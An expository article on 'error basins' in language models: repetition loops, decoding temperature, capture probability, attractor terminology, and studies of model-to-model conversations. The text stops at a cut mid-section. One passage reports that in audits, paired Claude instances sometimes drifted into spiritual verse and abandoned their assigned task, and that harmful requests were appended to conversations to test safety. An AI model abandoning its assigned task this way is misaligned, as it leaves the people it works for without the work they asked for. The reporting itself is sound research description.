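# Error basins in language models: states from which a model reliably degenerates

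## How a language model writes, and the vocabulary of basins

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Most of its continuations serve their purpose, but in some the model goes wrong and does not recover. For example, it may repeat the same sentence until it reaches the length limit, or restate one step of an argument in new words for pages. Such text is called degenerate output because it has stopped serving the task, which a reader can see without knowing the right answer. An error basin is a set of starting points from which a given model, run in a given way, almost always ends in degenerate output and stays there.

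The term "error basin" is not established. Researchers who studied repetition loops, circular reasoning and hallucination (fluent but false text) in 2025 and 2026 used several names for the idea. They took most of these names from dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what happens when a rule is applied repeatedly. Whether the names fit depends on how a model produces text and on what they mean in mathematics.

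### One token at a time

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words such as "ing". GPT-2, the OpenAI model of 2019 on which much of this research still relies, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 of them. Given a text, the model computes for every token in the vocabulary the probability that it comes next. A sampling program picks one token and appends it, and the model computes again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

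P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

A run is one complete generation from one input, and its trace is the text of the run. The model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers it acquired in training, do not change during a run, so the next token depends only on the text so far and the rule for picking tokens. That text is the state of the run. A run is a trajectory, a path on which the same procedure produces each state from the one before it. Because each token goes back in as input, a bad phrase becomes part of the input for every later token. An ordinary run cannot delete the phrase and can at best correct it in later text.

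In each step, the model turns every token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds an update. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. It gives each token a weighted average of vectors computed from that token and the ones before it, with the most weight on those that match best by a learned comparison. This is how a phrase from thirty lines earlier can raise the probability of the same phrase now. From the last token's hidden state in the final layer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, called the token's logit, z.

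Temperature enters when the logits become probabilities. The probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose that only two tokens are serious candidates and that the logit of one is higher by 2. At T = 1 the sampler picks that token 88 times in 100; at T = 0.5 it does so 98 times, and at T = 2 only 73 times. As T goes to zero the likeliest token wins every time, and this limit is greedy decoding. Other rules cut off the unlikely end of the distribution before sampling: top-k sampling keeps the k likeliest tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total.

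In theory, a greedy run from a given input can have only one trace, but small numerical differences in the hardware can change which of two closely scored tokens is chosen, and the texts differ from then on. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) had QwQ-32B continue the same unfinished text five times under greedy decoding and got two different traces, one with the correct answer and one without.

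Many current models write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer. Models whose training makes these chains long, with second attempts and returns to earlier steps, are called reasoning models. Their runs can go on for thousands of tokens, each fed back into the model as input.

### The likeliest text is dull

Researchers have studied these failures since the first models that wrote passable prose. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave GPT-2 Large the opening of web documents, at most 40 tokens, and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoding rules. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase, of two or more tokens, at least three times in a row. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of the continuations were repetitive, compared with 0.28% of the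 human texts. Beam search, which keeps several partial texts and looks for the most likely whole, had a rate of 28.94% when it kept sixteen. That rate overstates the improvement, because wider beams repeat less largely by stopping sooner.

Sampling from the full distribution at T = 1 nearly eliminated the repetition (0.22%) but produced nonsense. One continuation, about stranded whales, mentioned an animal called an "umidauda".

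A model trained to find human text probable still produces poor text when asked for the most probable text, because human text is not the most probable. Holtzman and colleagues compared the two using perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is. Human text scored 12.38 and greedy text 1.50. Their explanation, that people avoid stating the obvious, is a conjecture. They also found that, for nearly every phrase they tried, each repetition raised the probability of another, which bears more directly on loops.

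In GPT-2, the range of temperatures between the two failures is narrow. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) sampled continuations of 40 prompts at twelve temperatures. The share of coherent texts peaked at 82% at T = 0.8 and fell below 25% at both 0.6 and 0.9. The paper is a single-author review with small experiments of its own, written with the help of an AI assistant. Its coherence tests measure repetition and surprise rather than meaning, so a fluent but false text would pass.

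All this concerns GPT-2, which is a small, old model. Pipis and colleagues recount that looping became milder as models grew and as instruction tuning (further training on requests paired with good answers) improved, but that severe looping returned with reasoning models.

### Fixed points, attractors and basins

In its simplest form, a dynamical system is a set of states and a map, which is a rule that takes a state and returns the next one. If the rule is to halve a number, 80 becomes 40, 20, 10, 5 and so on toward zero, and −3 approaches zero as well. Zero halves to zero, so it is a fixed point, a state that the rule leaves unchanged. It is also an attractor, because nearby states move toward it. If a small disturbance moves the state from 0 to 0.1, further halving brings it back toward 0. Doubling has the same fixed point, but zero is not an attractor under doubling, because 0.1 becomes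 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and never returns.

The basin of an attractor is the set of starting states whose trajectories settle into it. Under repeated halving, the basin of zero is the whole number line. Under repeated squaring, it contains only the numbers strictly between −1 and 1, so it has an edge at each end. Starting from 0.9, the values run 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and on toward zero, while from 1.1 they run 1.21, 1.46, 2.14, 4.59 and grow without limit. Two starting values on either side of 1 can be arbitrarily close together and still have these different outcomes.

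An attractor can also be a cycle, a set of states that repeat in a fixed order. Under the rule "square the number and subtract one", 0 goes to −1 and −1 goes back to 0. If we start at 0.5, the values approach this cycle, and from the tenth step on they alternate between 0 and −1 to within 0.02.

Basins can be more complicated than the intervals in these examples. Newton's method solves an equation by repeatedly correcting a guess. For x³ − 2x² − 11x + 12 = 0, whose solutions are −3, 1 and 4, it reaches 4 from the guess 2.35287527, −3 from 2.35284172, and 4 again from 2.35283735. If language models have anything like basins, two prompts that look alike may lie in different ones.

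Under greedy decoding, a language model maps each text to the same text with the likeliest token appended. A loop that repeats one sentence forever is not strictly a cycle of this map, because the text grows at every step and the run never returns to an earlier state. Farid therefore reads statements about loops as statements about the most recent tokens only. At any temperature above zero, chance also plays a part, and the state determines only how likely the run is to go somewhere, not where it will go.

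His review also grades the support for each borrowed concept as proved in a simplified model, measured in real ones, or conjectured. It counts the idea that repetition loops are cycles as measured. It counts as conjecture the idea that prompts divide into those that fall into loops and those that do not, as starting points divide between basins.

### Three kinds of trajectory

The literature uses "trajectory" for three different paths, and what holds for one of them need not hold for another.

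One path is the sequence of hidden states a token takes through the layers while the text stays fixed. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call this a vertical trajectory. Each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step, and the path ends after as many steps as there are layers, between 6 and about 100. Because there is no long run in which the path could settle, "attractor" can only be meant loosely here. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) uses the word in this setting. It conjectures that the layers carry prompts about one concept, such as the Python programming language, to neighbouring regions however the prompts are worded. Bringing different wordings of one topic together is not degenerate and may simply be part of how a model works correctly.

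Another path, which Jaca and colleagues call horizontal, follows the hidden state of the newest token at a fixed layer as the text of a single run grows. The prompt is the starting state. Repetition loops and circular reasoning develop along this path. Jaca and colleagues added random disturbances of a fixed small size to the vectors that represent a prompt and let the model run on from each version. The runs stayed within a bounded region but drew apart in sudden jumps. This is good evidence that a run can be sensitive to its starting point. It does not show whether any of the diverging runs degenerated, since two runs can differ in every word while both remain sound.

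The remaining path is through turns, where each step is a complete run whose whole output becomes the input of the next. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences, then paraphrase the paraphrases, for fifteen rounds. The wording alternated, with each version resembling the one two rounds earlier. On a scale where 1 means that the two versions are always identical, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama-3-70B 0.60. The alternation persisted when the researchers switched prompts or models between rounds.

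Of the three cases, this one is closest to the textbook picture. The model sees only the latest paraphrase, so the state does not grow and the sequence can return to an earlier text. Even here, the scores show a close resemblance rather than an exact cycle. The recurring sentences are also good ones, so a system can have an attractor without any error.

How a loop of turns behaves depends largely on what it carries forward. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) distinguishes loops that append each output to the earlier text, loops that replace the earlier text with it, and loops that pass it back as a turn of dialogue. Only replacement keeps the state from growing. The paper also cautions that talk of attractors does not replace the older research on degeneration. This seems right, because calling a loop an attractor does not explain why the model stays in it.

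### Basins of weights

"Basin" has another meaning in machine learning. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error. Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape in which each possible set of weights is a location, and a basin is a region where the loss stays low. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, made increasingly large random changes to the weights of three models, each with seven or eight billion weights, and tested the altered models on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. The scores hardly moved until the changes reached a certain size, then collapsed. The flat region was wider in larger models. There was no flat region in the most damaging direction, where even a small change ruined the scores.

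A basin in weight space is a good place for a model to be, and the model doesn't move through it while writing because its weights are fixed. An error basin is a region of states, which a run can enter as the model writes.

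## What would count as an error basin

"Error basin" has no standard definition, and papers from 2026 use "basin" for different kinds of object. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) defines it as a ball in the space of hidden states, containing every state within a chosen distance of the model's average response to nearly empty prompts. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) proposes one basin for correct continuations and another for false ones, with a border close to the starting state. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Ko and Geiping use the word for the region where conversations between two copies of a model end. In the textbook sense, a basin is a set of starting states, so a study of end points alone cannot establish one.

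A working definition can keep the textbook sense if it also allows for chance.

### Capture probability

A model can continue from the same state s many times. Each run ends when the model finishes or uses up its token budget, the maximum length the operator allows. The capture probability q(s) is the chance that a run from s becomes degenerate and is still degenerate when the budget runs out. The error basin is the set of states with q(s) above a threshold such as 0.9.

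Capture probability adapts the committor function, which is used to study noisy physical systems and gives the probability that a trajectory reaches one set of states before another. *Data-driven methods to estimate the committor function in conceptual ocean models* (2023) describes the direct way to measure it, which is to start many runs from the same state and take the share that reach the target set first. The committor doesn't depend on what happens after arrival. In *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions*, Lindner and Hellmann (2018) instead stop each run at a random moment and take the probability that it is then in the target set. They note that this probability can be low either because the run never reaches the set or because it soon leaves. For well-behaved systems without noise, as the average stopping time grows without limit, their measure approaches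 1 for states inside the ordinary basin and 0 for states outside it. Capture probability follows the same idea but uses a fixed stopping time, the token budget.

One condition of the definition is that the test for degeneration must not depend on the basin. If the only sign of degeneration were that the run never recovered, the claim that runs in the basin do not recover would be true by definition. Instead, a program can check whether a text ends in the same phrase repeated many times, or a reader can check whether two pages contain any new step.

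The threshold is there to require that degeneration be reliable, but the value 0.9 is only a convention. Because q(s) is a proportion, an estimate from N runs has a standard error of about √(q(1 − q)/N). If 19 of 20 runs end in loops, the estimate is 0.95 with a standard error of 0.05, so it is only one standard error above 0.9. If 190 of 200 runs do, the standard error falls to 0.015. Under greedy decoding, q(s) is either 0 or 1, apart from hardware differences, so every prompt that fails once passes the threshold.

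Persistence means that the run is still degenerate at the end. If a model repeats a sentence four times and then moves on, the text is flawed, but the run never entered an error basin.

Finally, q(s) depends on the model, decoding rule, memory rule and token budget as well as the state. The same unfinished text may lead one model into a loop and another to an answer, and an experimenter can check this by giving both models the text. A toy model in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026) illustrates the role of temperature. It moves a point around a plane by applying maps that each bring points closer together. The choice of map depends on the point's position and the temperature. Below a critical temperature, the point stays in one small part of the plane. The paper offers this only as a qualitative picture, because language models do not strictly meet the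 condition that distances shrink.

A claim about a basin is incomplete unless it states the memory rule, which determines how much of the earlier text the model still sees. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, inserting 400 tokens of text caused a lasting move out of the starting cluster in about 36% of runs when the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, and in about half of runs when it kept everything.

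### A run with three states

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a model with three states: working, looping and finished. Each step is one sentence. At each step, a working run finishes with probability 0.01, enters a loop with probability 0.002, and otherwise keeps working. These numbers are illustrative.

The capture probability before a sentence is the average of the capture probabilities after it, weighted by how likely each outcome is. A finished run counts as 0, so

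q(working) = 0.988 × q(working) + 0.002 × q(looping) + 0.01 × 0

If no run ever leaves the loop, q(looping) is 1, and the equation gives q(working) = 0.002 / 0.012 = 1/6. The loop catches one run in six, although the risk in any single sentence is only one in 500. (This assumes a budget long enough for nearly every run to finish or loop, which takes 83 sentences on average.)

Now suppose a looping run can return to work. If the probability of returning is 0.0001 per sentence, about 90% of loops (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) last at least 1,000 sentences. Some of the runs that escape fall into the loop again before the end, which raises q(looping) to 0.92. If the probability is 0.05 per sentence, a loop lasts 20 sentences on average and almost none lasts 1,000.

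| Chance of leaving the loop, per sentence | Budget in sentences | q(looping) | q(working) | States in the basin at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.17 | looping |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.15 | looping |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.07 | none |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | none |

"Working" is never in the basin, although runs from it sometimes end in a loop. With a leaving probability of 0.0001, "looping" is in the basin at one budget and outside it at another, even though the loop is the same. Given enough time, a run will leave any loop it can leave, so whether the loop counts as a trap depends on how long the operator lets the run continue.

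The concept of an error basin is useful if the basin includes states whose text does not yet look wrong, since anyone can see when a run is looping. The example could include a fourth state, "faltering", in which the text does not yet meet the test for degeneration. After each sentence, a faltering run enters an inescapable loop with probability 0.1 and returns to work with probability 0.002. Its capture probability is (0.1 + 0.002 × 1/6) / 0.102, or 0.98. An operator who could recognise such a state would have time to stop the run or intervene. Experiments would have to show whether real models pass through states like this.

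### What the definition leaves out

A hard question leads into an error basin only if the model's runs degenerate, not merely if they end in wrong answers. Suppose a model gets a competition problem wrong in 95 of 100 runs, each time writing a tidy solution with a false result and then stopping. The failure rate is above the threshold, but this is not a basin, because no run is stuck and no reader could tell that anything was wrong without knowing the answer. The same problem would lead into a basin if, in nearly every run, the model kept restarting its search until the budget ran out.

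A single wrong answer doesn't reveal much either, because it is only one draw from the distribution of runs. A single loop is weak evidence about q(s), since even an ordinary "working" state in the example leads to a loop in one of every six runs.

A trigger input is a particular string that sets off a failure. It can lead a model into a basin, but the basin, if there is one, is a larger set that includes texts without the string. One test is to wait until the failure has begun, delete the trigger, and let the model continue. If the model recovers, the failure depended on the string. If it does not, the text it has written since the trigger is enough to sustain the failure.

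A stable correct answer is reliable and survives disturbance, so only the test for degeneration distinguishes it from an error basin. A capable model asked for the capital of France in twenty different wordings will name Paris each time, and will probably do so again after an irrelevant remark. An equally stable false answer is a harder case, because checking it requires facts from outside the text.

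### Correct repetition and alternating loops

A test for degeneration has to take the request into account, or at least check whether the output stops where it should, because repetitive text can be correct. For example, the decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats the digits 142857 forever. If a user asks for 600 decimal places, the correct output is those six digits repeated a hundred times. A simple repetition counter would flag this output, but it is not degenerate, because it does what the user asked. It becomes degenerate if the model continues past the 600th digit until it reaches its token limit.

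A run may also enter a loop, leave it, and enter another. Suppose it leaves any given loop with probability 0.05 per sentence, but 998 of every 1,000 departures lead straight into a different loop. Each loop lasts only 20 sentences on average, but the probability of getting out of looping altogether is just 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001 per sentence, as in the second row of the table, and 92% of these runs are still degenerate after 1,000 sentences. The basin in this case belongs to the whole family of loops, so a researcher who tracked each loop separately would miss it.

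If a run alternates between loops and sound text, the result depends on when the budget ends. Lindner and Hellmann offer a second measure that suits this case, the expected share of time a run spends in the target set. A run that spends 80% of its remaining sentences in loops is mostly degenerate, even if its last sentence is sound.

### Two copies in conversation

The best-known use of "attractor" for a language model concerns conversations rather than loops. In its May 2025 system card for Claude 4, the testing report released with the models, Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" attractor that appeared when it connected two instances of Claude Opus 4 and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, mutual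 gratitude, Sanskrit, emoji or empty messages. In 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per transcript on average, and one transcript contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times.

Later accounts sometimes apply the figure too broadly. Ko and Geiping report that over 90% of conversations went through the whole progression to its symbolic end, but the system card gives that percentage for the turn toward consciousness and uses only the word "most" for the later phase.

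The emoji spirals are repetitive enough to count as degeneration by any reasonable test. The gratitude and verse are harder to judge, because an open-ended conversation has no task for the model to abandon. Anthropic also ran automated audits in which the model did have a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, and saw the pattern within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. The drift into verse clearly abandoned the task there, but a 13% rate puts the audits' starting states, on average, far below a threshold of 0.9. When the two instances could end their conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, usually before anything spiritual began. The pattern therefore depended on a protocol that kept the conversation going, and any claim that it is a basin would have to include that protocol.

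Where such conversations end up also depends on the model. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), copies of seven models held open-ended conversations of 60 messages, and a Claude model sorted the stages into phases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual phases in the first half and stayed there, which is better evidence of persistence than the system card gives. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not reach them. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third party's summary of tests in Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the most common theme of such conversations as consciousness for Sonnet 4 (about 72%), "performativity" for Opus 4.6 (46%) and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (50%).

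Lopez-Sola and colleagues then added harmful requests to the end of the finished conversations. The share of safe replies rose for every model that had room to improve, and it rose more when the conversation had ended in the bliss state. The comparison between bliss and other conversations is weak because most of the bliss conversations came from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, while most of the others came from GPT-4.1 nano and Grok. For DeepSeek, a conversation about arithmetic also made harmful requests less successful, so the spiritual content may have had little to do with the effect. Still, these results don't suggest that the bliss state damages later replies, and a stable pattern should not count as an error merely because it is odd.

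Ko and Geiping tried to show more rigorously that each model has its own region of this sort. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, represented each message's meaning as a vector, and looked at where the debates ended. Debates between copies of the same model began close together and moved apart into regions typical of each model. Their separation score divides the mean squared distance between one model's end points and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own end points (their mean squared distance from their centre). They count regions as separate when the score is above 1, and the eight models they scored ranged from 1.50 to 4.08.

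The score cannot fall below 1, however. The mean squared distance between two sets of points equals the squared distance between their centres plus the spread of both sets, so with spreads W(A) and W(B) and a distance d between the centres,

score(A) = 1 + (W(B) + d²) / W(A)

Two sets with the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the eight models score less. For these four, the score cannot show that the regions are separate, although they may be, since a tighter neighbouring set could also lower the score.

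The repeated runs are better evidence. The debates still separated by model when both copies had a neutral role instead of opposing ones, and selected debates run with three random seeds returned to similar regions. In debates between different models, Claude Haiku drew its partners toward its own region, while GPT-4.1 nano moved easily toward the regions of other models. This is more than a count of how often an outcome occurs, but it measures one model's influence on another rather than a model's return to a region after a disturbance.

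### Whether the word explains anything

The fullest argument that basin language explains something comes from Kelly, in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*. Step by step, it runs as follows:

1. A level of description is worth having if it raises questions that the neighbouring levels cannot express.
2. Whether a mode of behaviour is harder to leave than to enter, and whether a run leaves it gradually or all at once, are questions of this kind.
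3. The usual accounts treat generation as a series of draws from a probability distribution, as the work of circuits inside the network, or as the expression of beliefs and intentions. None of them treats it as a process with a direction.
4. If runs do have stable modes with unequal costs of entry and exit, a description in terms of trajectories and basins explains something that the other accounts cannot.

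Kelly is explicit that nobody has established the condition in the last step and offers a test rather than results.

The third premise is too strong. Next-token probabilities fully determine capture probability, which we can estimate by sampling many continuations and counting how many are captured. Describing generation as a series of draws is therefore enough to express everything in the working definition. This leaves the more modest claim, which Kelly also makes, that such patterns are impractical to derive from next-token probabilities. Nobody can tell q(s) from the next-token distribution at s without running the model further, just as it is hard to see a one-in-six risk of failure in the example's 0.002 risk per sentence. Describing whole runs saves work and can suggest where to look, even if it adds nothing new to the system.

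Against this stands the objection that "basin" only renames the fact that the model often fails here:

1. By definition, a state is in the error basin if more than 90% of runs from it end up degenerate.
2. To say that a run failed because its state was in the basin is then to say that it failed because runs from that state nearly always fail.
3. Restating a frequency does not explain it.
4. So the word adds nothing.

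The first three steps are correct and apply to the working definition given here. They apply even more clearly to the definition in Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). *Manifold of Failure* uses "basin" for connected regions of prompts whose single replies score above 0.5 on a scale of harm, and this definition doesn't involve trajectories. But the conclusion holds only for claims about the failure rate alone. A basin in the mathematical sense also has neighbouring states, a pull toward an attractor and a boundary, and a failure rate measured at one state doesn't imply any of these.

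### What a basin claim must predict

If a state belongs to a basin, similar states should lead to the same outcome. Some of this similarity is automatic, so it isn't evidence of a basin. Because q(s) is the average of the capture probabilities one token later, a state with q = 0.99 can have at most a 10% chance of moving to one below 0.9; otherwise the average would be below 0.99. So when a run is deep in the basin, its next states will mostly be in the basin too, whatever the cause of the failure. It is more informative to test texts that the run did not produce, such as a paraphrase, the same text with a name changed, or the same text with an early sentence removed. Researchers need to decide in advance which changes count as small, because otherwise they can always find some similar states that lead to the same outcome.

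If a state is an error basin, a run should also return to its degenerate pattern more often than chance after a change to the text or the activations. The chance rate has to be measured, because even without a disturbance, two runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*. A failure rate measures only what happens without intervention. Two states can both have q = 0.95 even if a single inserted sentence rescues nearly every run from one and almost none from the other.

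Kelly proposes training a probe, a small classifier that detects from the hidden states whether a run is in a certain mode. The experimenter then adds vectors to the hidden states to find the smallest push that moves the run into the mode and the smallest that moves it out. The asymmetry coefficient is the exit push divided by the entry push. If each token is simply sampled based on the preceding text, Kelly expects a coefficient near 1. If training has made refusals and apologies easy to enter, the coefficient should exceed 1 for them but not for neutral modes such as wordiness. If a mode lasts because its own text sustains it, leaving should be harder than entering, but the exit should be gradual. In Kelly's account, a mode, neutral or not, has a basin only if it withstands small pushes and then gives way suddenly.

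The line between self-sustaining text and a basin is less clear than this scheme suggests. If the state is the text, a basin could arise because the text makes more text like it likely, so both accounts can be true. Kelly considers the strongest test to be whether a run is harder to move out of the same state when it arrived there by a different route. But the text alone determines the next-token probabilities, so this effect can appear only if "same state" means something broader, such as "currently refusing", and it may then only reflect differences between the texts.

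Finally, a basin has a boundary. In a noisy system, a natural choice is the set of states from which either outcome is equally likely. *Geometric early warning indicator from stochastic separatrix structure* (2026) draws the boundary this way for an ecosystem model that can switch between a background state and a bloom. For a language model, the boundary would be where q(s) = 1/2, and states between 1/2 and 0.9 would be more likely than not to fail but not yet in the error basin. To look for the boundary, a researcher can cut a failed trace at many points, restart the model many times from each, and plot q along the text. If the boundary is sharp, q stays low for a long time and then rises within a few sentences, as it would between "working" at 1/6 and "faltering" at 0.98. If q instead rises gradually over hundreds of sentences, the run has no distinct boundary, and a curve of failure rates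 describes it better. The measurement takes a lot of compute, since 50 cuts with 200 runs from each add up to 10,000 runs for a single trace.

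## Repetition loops and what keeps them going

Word-for-word repetition is the simplest kind of degenerate output and the one researchers know most about. A program can find the loop onset, the point in a trace where the repetition begins. The text after that is regular enough to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the same tokens in successive cycles, and these rise from one cycle to the next. It is harder to tell whether they rise enough to keep a run in the loop, and which parts of the model cause the increase.

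### Each repeat raises the odds of the next

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic measurement of repetition loops in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a model of 750 million weights, about the size of GPT-2 Large, on Wikipedia articles and compared the probability of the same token in different contexts. For example, they could compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love", where the sentence has already appeared once.

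The experiment used three sets of 1,000 sentences, one from Wikipedia, one from books and one made of random tokens. The researchers gave the model each sentence repeated 100 times in a row. For each repetition, they recorded the average probability of the sentence's tokens and the share of tokens that had become more likely than in the first copy. They also recorded how many of these were now the model's top choice, which greedy decoding would pick.

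A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens in all three sets. All three measures then climbed with each added copy before levelling off. Even in a random string that began "fría backed rounds Manganiello", the probability of "rounds" rose. The measures rose faster and reached higher levels for sentences with a higher initial probability. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, so a model's own text is especially prone to the effect. Human writers almost never repeat themselves this way, and in the Wikipedia corpus only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

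Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. But a researcher had pasted in the text 100 times, and the model might treat its own loops differently. The appendix of *Learning to Break the Loop* therefore follows one loop that the model wrote itself, about a crater "located on the southern edge of the northern highlands". The probability of "located" rose in the same way. Xu and colleagues did not average over many such loops, partly because real ones don't always repeat exactly. In one continuation, about the film character Fast Eddie, nearly the same sentence recurs with a new year each time (2010, 2012, 2013), so a test for exact repetition would miss it.

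A newer result comes from work on pruning, which removes parts of a trained network so that it takes less compute to run. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave a model repeated copies of a sentence about a cemetery "designed to be a peaceful place" and plotted each token's probability from cycle to cycle. The probabilities quickly approached a ceiling, and the researchers describe the resulting repetition as nearly deterministic. Because the plot covers only one sentence, it confirms the shape of the curve but not how high the probabilities typically rise.

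They also measured repetition in ordinary runs by having Llama models write 200 tokens after 50-token openings from Wikipedia articles. Under greedy decoding, repeated segments made up most of the text in 26.6% of the unpruned model's continuations, and in about 63% after pruning and further training. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 cut the rates to 5.9% for the unpruned model and 12% to 15% for the pruned ones.

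### Rising confidence and loops without an exit

If each cycle makes the next more likely, it is tempting to conclude that the run can never get out. That doesn't follow. Let eₖ be the chance that a run leaves the loop on cycle k, given that it is still looping when the cycle begins. The chance that it never leaves is the product

(1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × (1 − e₃) × …

This product is positive exactly when every eₖ is below 1 and the sum e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + … is finite. Since 1 − e is never larger than exp(−e), the product of the first n factors is at most exp(−(e₁ + … + eₙ)), which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the escape chances eventually stay below 1/2, where 1 − e is at least exp(−2e), so the product of the remaining factors stays above zero.

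If the escape chance halves with every cycle, so that eₖ = 1/2ᵏ, the sum is 1 and about 29% of runs never leave the loop. If instead eₖ = 1/(k + 1), which gives 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the model's confidence still rises toward certainty with every cycle, but the sum is infinite. The chance of still looping after n cycles is then 1/(n + 1), so every run eventually leaves. The last column of the table has a constant escape chance of 1%, as it would be if confidence levelled off just short of certainty.

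| Cycles completed | Still looping if eₖ = 1/2ᵏ | Still looping if eₖ = 1/(k + 1) | Still looping if eₖ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 10 | 29% | 9% | 90% |
| 100 | 29% | 1% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 0.1% | 0.004% |

After 100 cycles, a larger share of runs remain in the loop with the constant 1% chance of exit than in either of the others, although all of its runs will eventually leave. A budget of 2,500 tokens allows only 100 cycles of 25 tokens. We therefore cannot tell from a curve of rising confidence whether a loop is inescapable or just lasts longer than the budget.

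The chance of escape per cycle also rises with the length of the cycle, because an exact repeat requires the sampler to pick the right token every time. If each of 25 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the chance of an exact repeat is 0.99²⁵, or 78%, and the exact repetition breaks within four or five cycles on average, though the run may fall back into the loop after a changed word. The *Appendix of ‘Learning to Break the Loop’* reports much lower ceilings for Wikipedia sentences, divided into five groups by initial probability. Even after 100 copies, no group's average token probability was much above 0.6. For a ten-token sentence with that average, the chance of an exact repeat is at most 0.6¹⁰, about 0.6%. Sampling from the full distribution would break such a loop almost at once, which fits the near absence of repetition that Holtzman and colleagues found for GPT-2 at T = 1. Loops that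 a model writes itself can start from higher probabilities and may reach higher ceilings.

There is also a general reason why full sampling cannot trap a run forever. Most current language models are transformers, which rescale the last hidden state to a standard size before computing the logits. This limits the logits, so at each step every token, including the one that ends the text, has a probability above some fixed minimum. Rounding aside, every run would therefore stop eventually, though the wait could be extremely long.

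A strictly inescapable loop therefore requires a decoding rule that removes the exits. Greedy decoding does so whenever the loop's next token is the likeliest at every position. Nucleus sampling can do it too, as an identity from Lee and colleagues makes clear. At a given point in a loop, let a be the total probability of the tokens in the nucleus that continue the loop. Let b, the escape mass, be that of the tokens in the nucleus that leave it. The probability of staying is

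a / (a + b)

In nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, a loop token whose probability reaches 0.9 is the only token that can be sampled. Suppose every token in a 25-token cycle has a probability of 0.92. Sampling from the full distribution would break the exact repetition in 88% of cycles, while nucleus sampling would never break it as long as the probabilities stayed at or above 0.9.

Lee and colleagues separate the risk of entering a loop from the risk of staying in it. Their upper bound on the probability of degeneration is the chance of ever entering the loop multiplied by ρ^ℓ, where ρ is the highest probability of staying for one more step and ℓ is the number of steps the loop needs to dominate the text. A small drop in ρ can lower this bound sharply. Over 100 steps, reducing ρ from 0.99 to 0.97 cuts ρ^ℓ from 37% to 5%. The bound covers only one visit to the loop. If a run leaves and re-enters,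 its total risk can exceed the bound because each visit adds another chance of degeneration.

They also tested how easily a run can be diverted from a loop as it begins. In the looping texts among 1,000 continuations, they replaced the first two tokens of the loop with alternatives from the model's two most likely candidates, then let the model continue. The loop rate fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under nucleus sampling. The greedy result is stronger evidence that the replacement works, because an unaltered greedy run would have looped again. Under sampling, some of the looping runs would not have looped on a second attempt anyway, and the before-and-after figures don't separate that from the effect of the replacement.

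About three in five greedy loops depended on the two tokens, and the rest of the runs looped anyway. Under the working definition, a state with a capture probability of 1 is often only two plausible tokens away from one with a capture probability of 0, as one would expect near the edge of a basin. This result doesn't show how hard it is to leave a loop that has run for twenty cycles.

### Heads that copy

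The best-understood source of self-reinforcement is a pair of attention heads. Each layer's attention has several heads, and each head learns its own way of weighting earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely after the next A.

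*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, explains the mechanism with the sequence ABCAB, in which the next token should be C. It takes two steps:

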